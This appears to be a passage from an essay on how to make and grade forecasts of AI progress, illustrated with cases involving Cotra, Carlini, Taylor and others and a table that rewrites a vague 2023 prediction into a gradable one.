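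Whether to raise an alarm depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, as well as on the probability of the threat. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* points out that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to prevent one attack. A commenter replied that the neighbours have less to lose. If an attack is only ten times as bad for them as a wasted trip, they should come when the chance of an attack is above 10%, whereas the shepherd should call whenever it is above 1%. At a 5% chance, the shepherd should therefore call even though the neighbours should stay at home.

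Much of the quarrel over AI warnings is about what response a given risk justifies. A 5% chance of disaster could easily justify paying for outside tests of a new model, which cost little, but might not justify halting all development. Anyone who warns of disaster should have to state its probability, and the response should depend on that probability and on what the response costs.

Others mistakenly treat doubt about a forecast as reassurance. Alexander uses the term "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for concluding that everything is probably fine because the model may be wrong. But a wrong model can err in either direction, and Bio Anchors put AGI later than most forecasters now do. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) also lists the mistake of treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, sees this as a mistake even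 though he thinks transformative AI is likely a decade away.

Uncertainty doesn't justify assuming the worst either. Carlini wrote in 2025 that he wouldn't be surprised if language models outperformed experts at most economically useful thinking within three to five years, but he also wouldn't be surprised if, after five years, they were only cheaper and somewhat better. A sensible plan has to work reasonably well in both cases.

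### Rules for better forecasts

**Stated criteria and a named judge make forecasts easier to grade.** Cotra's forecast that AI would probably not write a paper for a top mathematics journal in 2026 was hard to grade. By August AI had proved over a dozen open results, but people told her that it could not explain its work well enough to write the paper. She had been thinking mainly about the mathematics, so she said AI had beaten the forecast "in spirit", but that it was unclear whether it had literally done so. Michael Druggan's bet with another social media user avoids this kind of dispute because a named third person will decide on 31 December 2030 whether AI has produced any interesting mathematical research. The loser will pay the winner $1,000.

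Precise criteria can bias a forecast because, as Cotra notes, the tasks she could specify easily are also disproportionately easy for AI. Her list also included organising a wedding for 100 guests, which AI was nowhere near doing. A forecaster who uses only easily specified tasks will tend to overestimate how quickly AI is improving at everything else.

Forecasters should give a distribution, because readers learn far more from it than from a single year. In 2025, for example, Mowshowitz named 2031 as his median for AGI but added that he would have no "right to be surprised" if it came in 2028 or took a good while longer.

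Ranges also let us measure overconfidence. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) gave readers about 30 questions. For half, readers gave the probability of an event, and for the other half, a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. He promised to send participants their answers every January from 2026 to 2030. On 15 ranges, a well-calibrated reader would miss three or fewer about 94% of the time, and five or more about 1% of the time. Five misses would therefore be a strong sign that the ranges were too narrow, though one surprising year for AI could cause several misses at once. Carlini expected many people to fail, and wrote that the confident people he talked to would have been just as confident five years earlier, and completely wrong.

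**Forecasts should separate what AI can do from what people do with it and what happens as a result.** Early in 2025 Miles Brundage wrote that AI capabilities dangerous enough to cause a very serious incident, with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths, seemed likely to arrive that year. Taylor judged this "likely false" because there was no strong sign of it. But the prediction was about what AI *could* cause, and a year without a disaster does not show that AI lacked the ability. Brundage could have given one probability for a system passing a specified test and another for an actual incident.

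The use of AI can also lag behind its capabilities for mundane reasons. Taylor predicted that AI would probably not learn to finish the video game *Ocarina of Time* by 2033 under strict rules, including less than 100 hours of practice on Zelda games. A commenter expected AI to do it before then, and guessed that a serious engineering effort would have a 25% chance of succeeding within two years. But the commenter thought it unlikely to happen soon, partly because the task has no obvious economic value.

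**Forecasters can improve their forecasts by varying the input they know least about.** When Cotra wrote Bio Anchors, she knew of estimates that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a task every 13 to 36 months. With her other growth rates and a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, the two ends of that range give 2042 and 2052. A tenfold change in her biological estimates would move the date much less. Testing both ends would have shown that algorithmic progress deserved more of her time. But algorithms improved faster than even the fast end of the range, so it is also worth trying values beyond the available evidence.

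Modellers should also choose their inputs before they see the resulting date. Otherwise they can keep adjusting their guesses until the date looks reasonable. Lifland and colleagues tried to do this in August 2026, but disclosed that Lifland had first looked at the output of a simpler model. They also allowed for mistakes they had not found. Co-author Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

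**Forecasters can improve their forecasts by naming early signs and saying how much those signs would change their minds.** In the discussion of Taylor's word puzzle, Taylor wrote seven more problems and kept them offline so that no model could train on the answers. Taylor expected the best model to solve fewer than four of the eight by the end of 2024, and said that a better result might mean AI was advancing 1.6 times as fast in the short term as expected. Few forecasters make such commitments before the result is known. Carlini similarly wrote that he would become much more sceptical of rapid self-improvement if nobody showed, within a year or two, how to train the next generation of models on the outputs of the current one.

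**Forecasters should revise on a schedule**, because people who update only after dramatic news will overreact to it. The AI Futures Project aims to publish new forecasts every quarter, though its second-quarter update for 2026 slipped to August. Regular revision also exposes ambiguities in earlier forecasts. In that update, Lifland and colleagues admitted that they had never been clear about whether their dates accounted for governments slowing AI down, and that some of them had been assuming the opposite of what their documents implied. From then on, all their forecasts assumed no such slowdown.

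**Forecasters should grade slow forecasts too.** Cautious forecasters rarely go back and check theirs, but FutureSearch, a forecasting company, is an exception. It studied the models behind *AI 2027* before publication and concluded that superhuman coders would take longer than Kokotajlo and Lifland expected. A year later, one of its forecasters wrote that the scenario had felt far-fetched at the time but that many of its specific predictions now seemed "scarily close" to reality.

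Some sceptics have made predictions that are easier to check. Gary Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no system would solve more than four of the tasks he and Brundage had chosen, and he was right. Taylor G. Lunt, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, argues that language models have become better only at shallow thinking and remain terrible at the deep thinking that produces new ideas. Lunt predicts that AI will not substantially speed up software projects by the end of 2027. "Substantially" is vague, but Lunt also makes the checkable prediction that nobody will make a game of 2025 quality in a single month by July 2027. If somebody does, Lunt's failed prediction should get as much publicity as Musk's.

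### A vague claim, rewritten

Siqi Chen's "god as a servant" prediction of November 2023 breaks most of these rules. The version below shows one way to fix it, using invented probabilities because Chen gave none.

| Part | Chen's wording | Gradable version |
|---|---|---|
| First outcome | "Have a god as a servant" | Anyone can pay for an AI that completes, without help, at least 90 of 100 office jobs that each take a professional a week |
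| Second outcome | "Be dead" | AI has killed more than half of the world's population |
| Third outcome | None | Neither of these |
| Deadline | "Within 3 years" | 30 November 2026 |
| Probabilities | "Will" | 30%, 5% and 65% |
| Judge | None | Professionals in ten occupations, who grade the work without knowing who did it |
| Early sign | None | By the end of 2025, AI completes 90 of 100 jobs that take one day |

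The organisers would choose the 100 jobs in 2023 and keep them secret. The forecaster would also give probabilities for later years, such as a 55% chance of the first outcome by the end of 2030, so that the forecast could still be tested after a miss in 2026.

Nobody ran this test, but there is little doubt that the third outcome happened. People are alive, and in the data from OpenAI and Google that Naam analysed, AI could reliably do only tasks that take staff around ten minutes. The forecaster's 30% for the first outcome gets a Brier score of 0.09, while someone who took Chen's "will" to mean 90% would get 0.81. A forecaster who checked the early sign would also have lowered the 30% a year before the deadline, because at the end of 2025 the best model on METR's list succeeded only half the time at tasks of about five hours.
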